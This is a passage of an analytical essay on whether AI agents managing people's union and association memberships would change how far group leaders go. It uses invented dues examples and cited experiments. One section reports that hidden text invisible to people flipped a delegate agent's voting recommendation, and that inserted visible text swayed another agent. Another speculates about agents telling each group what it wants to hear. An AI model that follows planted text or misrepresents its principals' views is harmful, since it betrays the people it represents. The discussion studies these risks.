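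*HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory that records how credible each preference is, where it applies and whether the user has withdrawn it. In tests where agents used tools for a user, this memory produced more consistent results than giving the agent the user's full history. It could keep both of the worker's preferences, but it passes on only what it selects as relevant to the current request. If a union ballot describes the line only in terms of jobs, the agent that votes may never receive the worker's preference for a quiet street.

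## Whether groups would still be restrained if agents managed the memberships

Truman thought union leaders hold back because they fear losing members who have other loyalties. Those members can quit, complain or stop turning up. An agent could do most of this for the transport worker by paying her dues, casting her votes, answering the union's surveys and deciding how much support the union gets. The leader would then have to worry about what the agent will do.

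Few people have delegated this much to AI agents. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes American voters who ask AI to research their ballots and even to help choose a candidate, but who still vote themselves. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) goes much further, proposing to give every citizen an AI agent that votes on each law according to its owner's views. In Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall imagines a delegate that also follows council meetings and files public comments. Neither proposal addresses whether such delegates would change how far a union or a homeowners' association is willing to go.

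No published experiment appears to have measured how group leaders behave when agents manage the memberships. Experiments have tested some of the steps involved, but claims about the effect on leaders still rest on argument.

### What the leader stands to lose

In an invented example, a union has 100 members who each pay 1 a year in dues, and 40 of them own houses near the planned track. The leader is considering a hard line, demanding the full plan and refusing to negotiate. This would be worth 30 to her, in the same units as the dues, through prestige and the enthusiasm of other members.

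If all 40 homeowners would quit over the hard line, taking it would cost the group's leader 40 members' dues, so she moderates. Suppose instead that agents manage the 40 memberships. The agents don't quit, because membership also brings legal help and better pay, but they withhold the quarter of the dues that funds campaigns. The hard line then costs her the equivalent of only 10 members' dues, so she takes it.

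This comparison assumes that the homeowners would really have quit. If only one in ten would have, the leader would have lost only 4, and the agents raise her loss to 10. Agents that withhold a quarter of the dues put more pressure on the leader than people do only if fewer than a quarter of the divided members would have quit.

More pressure doesn't always change her decision, however. A leader who gains 30 takes the hard line whether it costs her 4 or 10.

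| Leader's gain from the hard line | All 40 would quit (loss of 40) | Agents withhold a quarter (loss of 10) | One in ten would quit (loss of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Moderates | Moderates | Takes the hard line |
| 30 | Moderates | Takes the hard line | Takes the hard line |
| 50 | Takes the hard line | Takes the hard line | Takes the hard line |

Research on cross-pressure has mostly measured voting and campaigning, not resignations, so the number of divided members who would quit is unknown. The share could be low, judging by the voters in Erie County who lost interest, since a member who has lost interest may go on paying dues for years. But a leader also needs people to join pickets and knock on doors. An agent can't do either, so the worker can still withhold her own labour whatever her agent does with her money.

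### Agents that notice, object and set conditions

Agents might restrain groups more than divided members do, because they can follow union business that those members would ignore. They can also influence what a group decides. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,947 discussions in which agents divided a budget among four priorities on behalf of simulated people. The agents reliably moved the result toward the preferences of the people they represented. A divided member who would have skipped a meeting might therefore still affect its outcome through an agent.

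But her influence would depend on how she instructed her agent. Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. They also had more influence when they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 instead of one of the four other models. A divided member who wants to stay on good terms with everyone may well ask her agent to be accommodating, while members who care only about the railway don't have that reason to. The union's position could then lean toward the single-minded members even if they weren't a majority.

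The agent must also know what she wants. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* reports an experiment in which about thirty Stanford students each trained an agent by talking to it, then had it vote on ten shareholder proposals. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is no longer current. They matched the students' own votes 62 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Two agents matched every vote. One agent's student had asked it for the hardest questions it could think of, and the other's had told it to argue with him.

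If agents voted with 62 percent accuracy, a leader would learn little from the votes about how divided her members are. Suppose 60 members want the full plan and 40 don't, and the agents' errors are equally common on both sides. The agents would vote about 52 to 48. She would see more opposition than there is, but much of it would come from the agents of members who want the plan.

Speed is a further advantage. Suppose that all 40 homeowners would quit, but take six months on average to do so. The leader then loses only 20 in the first year of the hard line, so if she faces re-election at the end of that year, she may accept the loss for a gain of 30. If agents left on the first day, she would lose the full 40. If they stayed but withheld half the dues from the first day, she would lose 20, the same as with the slower people.

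Withholding money restrains the leader only if it depends on what she does. An agent that only looks for savings might cut the campaign money whatever position the union took, because one member's contribution hardly affects the campaign. If all 100 agents did this, the leader would lose 25 either way and would have no reason to moderate. To restrain her, the agents would have to say something like "we pay in full as long as the route avoids the houses", and she would have to believe them.

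Software can make such promises binding. In a second exercise with the same class, the students' agents could trade votes for tokens. Once an agent had accepted a deal, the program enforced it, even if the agent later tried to vote differently. A union could accept conditional dues in the same way, but no experiment has tested this.

### Support split issue by issue

Truman's members must either stay in a group or leave it entirely. A homeowner who objects to her union's railway policy can't resign without also losing its help with pay and safety. This makes members reluctant to quit, but it also means that when one does, the leader loses all of that member's support over a single issue. An agent managing her memberships could back the union on pay and oppose it on the railway.

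*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* shows that models can detect where people depart from their own side. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 people chose between pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Models trained on half of the participants then predicted the other half's choices from their political leaning and other personal details. Six models were each tested on four combinations of voter and programme. In 21 of the 24 cases, they did better than simply predicting that people always prefer the proposals of their side's candidate. These models are now outdated, and the best got about 77 percent of choices right.

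The study tested predictions of individual choices, so what a party or union would do if its supporters split their support in this way is still guesswork. Splitting could reduce what a leader loses when she offends divided members, as in the dues illustration, but it could also make their disagreement visible. If the city council can see that only 60 of her 100 members back the full plan, her hard line is less persuasive and may gain her only 18 instead of 30. She would still take it if she lost 10 by doing so. With 60 divided members instead of 40, however, the gain would fall to 12 and the loss would rise to 15, so she would moderate.

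The members' agents might also accept side payments in return for the members staying. Suppose all 40 homeowners would quit over the hard line, but each would stay for a benefit that costs the union 0.5, such as a discount on dues. The leader could pay them 20 in total, keep her gain of 30 and come out 10 ahead. A human leader would struggle to negotiate 40 separate deals, but software could do it in an afternoon. The homeowners in the union might be no worse off, but their neighbours outside it would face the full plan without compensation. Side payments would therefore remove the protection that the restraint Truman described gave those neighbours as a by-product.

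There is slight evidence that agents can make such trades. In the class exercise, each agent had 100 tokens and voted on the three proposals that had most divided the students. One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the proceeds on the other two. The student thought this part of the session best matched his preferences. Free Systems allows that it may have been a fluke. Many other agents paid for votes they already had, and one switched sides on the issue its student cared about most. Hardly any of the agents had been told how much their students cared about each issue or what they would give up for it. A divided member's agent would need that information to bargain for her.

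An agent might also tell each group what that group wants to hear, if neither can check what the agent tells the other. Both leaders would then overestimate their support, and both might take a hard line. Anthis and colleagues tested a milder form of dishonesty by telling some agents to exaggerate when they stated their principals' preferences as numbers. Accurate numbers gave an agent the most influence, exaggerated numbers gave it less, and giving no numbers gave it the least. That is mildly reassuring, though each agent had only one group to please.

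Lavi worries that voters can shift toward extreme views, and proposes protecting some values with separate procedures for different kinds of law, as constitutions do. A union could similarly require a two-thirds vote for any demand that affects members' homes. The 40 homeowners could then block the full plan as long as their agents voted, even if the leader did not fear losing them.

### Many members, few models

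A leader who wants the full plan could also try to change how the agents read it. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Hall describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 an account of his views on corporate governance and asking it about a shareholder proposal at Microsoft. It recommended voting no for the reasons he would have given. He then added text, visible to the model but not to people, claiming that large investors supported the proposal, and the agent changed its recommendation to yes.

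Hall also built an agent to imitate ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, and it agreed with the firm on more than 90 percent of 35 proposals. It was harder to sway than a model not instructed to imitate ISS, but he got it to change its position on one proposal by adding a visible section that called the subject a priority for investors. These demonstrations show that such attacks can work but don't reliably establish how often they succeed. According to Stanford GSB's *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, Hall's research group, Free Systems, releases new research every week, so its experiments are best read as quick trials. He expects the same weakness wherever people let AI handle their votes, such as in union elections and votes on homeowners' association bylaws.

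Manipulation would be easier if most members' agents ran on the same few models. Human advice on shareholder votes is already similarly concentrated. Free Systems reports that ISS and its competitor Glass Lewis control over 90 percent of that market. *Liquid Democracy* (Hall, 2025) also lists concentrated votes among the problems of systems that let people delegate their votes to each other.

Different models may also lean the same way. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) describes an experiment during Japan's 2026 election in which five models from three companies overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voter profiles with left-leaning views. The party held less than 1 percent of lower-house seats, according to Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger*. The researchers attribute the recommendations to the sources available to the models,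 which could read the party's website but had no access to many newspapers. Similarly, a union that publishes everything online could have an advantage over an association that emails its newsletter to members.

Uniform agents would also change the leader's calculation. Suppose her demand ranges from 0 (a moderate plan) to 1 (the full plan), and she gains 30 times its size. The 40 homeowners differ in how much they will tolerate, so a demand of 0.5 drives out half of them and the full plan drives out all. At 0.5 she gains 15 and loses 20. Any demand above 0 leaves her worse off, so she stays with the moderate plan.

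If all 40 instead have the same agent, which leaves only if the demand exceeds 0.5, their average tolerance is unchanged, but the leader can demand exactly 0.5, gain 15 and lose nobody. If she goes further, she loses all 40 at once, so the agents set a firm limit, but it is well beyond the moderate plan. She could find that limit by subscribing to the same model and testing drafts on it.

Agents with different instructions can still sound alike. On Habermolt, Low and colleagues' deliberation platform, opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users were more alike than opinions based on an interview about the topic. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 such opinions opened with the same phrase. Longer user profiles didn't make the opinions more distinctive. A leader who read 40 nearly identical objections might reasonably discount them as the model's opinion.

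Agents can also copy each other. Free Systems describes a prototype that seals three agents' forecasts before any agent can see the others'. A union could collect its members' ballots in the same way, but agents that share a model or a source still wouldn't be independent.

If agents also draft the union's position, they may agree on something too vague to restrain anyone. Anthis and colleagues first had agents write policy statements, but the agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round, so the team switched to budgets to create real conflict. Low and colleagues found that the statements most agents recognised as their own tended to be general, and that statements lost support when they named an actor or a deadline. A union might therefore adopt "better transit that respects neighbourhoods" and leave its leader to choose the route.

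### What divided members carry between groups

Divided members can influence a group without threatening to leave it. A train driver who lives beside the proposed route can tell her colleagues why the neighbours dread construction at night, and tell the neighbours why the drivers need the work. Either group may soften its demands because it understands the other better, even if holding firm would not have cost it any dues.

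Some philosophers who write about AI agents and democracy argue that people shouldn't delegate this part of politics. They think people learn to consider each other's interests by dealing with each other directly, and a proxy that delivers someone's position can't do that learning for her. This argument is about the purpose of participation, so it would still apply if agents represented people perfectly.

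The closest experimental evidence comes from the part of the study by Anthis and colleagues that involved 746 real people. Each person divided a budget among four priorities before and after a discussion. When people spoke for themselves, their allocations changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points. When an agent interviewed them and spoke for them, their allocations changed by 13.9 points. The difference is statistically convincing but small, which might suggest that people who delegate lose little of what they would learn from a discussion.

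Two features of the experiment weaken that conclusion. People who divide a budget twice will probably give somewhat different answers, and there was no control group that simply answered twice, so some of the change in both conditions may be noise. More importantly, the participants who spoke for themselves were talking to four AI agents. The experiment therefore compared two ways of dealing with software and couldn't measure what people lose when they stop meeting each other.

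On Habermolt, only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform ever revised one. Some of the others may have read their agents' work and approved of it. But a worker who never looks at what her agent tells the association will learn little from the exchange and have little to pass on to her colleagues.

Human members may not have carried many views between groups either. People in Elmira seldom voiced political differences in private conversation, and Mutz's respondents who disliked conflict tended to hold back around people who disagreed with them. An agent could raise the neighbours' objections at every union meeting without embarrassing anyone. No one has tested whether the other members would take those objections as seriously from an agent as from a colleague. The worker's agent could handle the dues and routine ballots, and tell her which meetings to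 attend in person.
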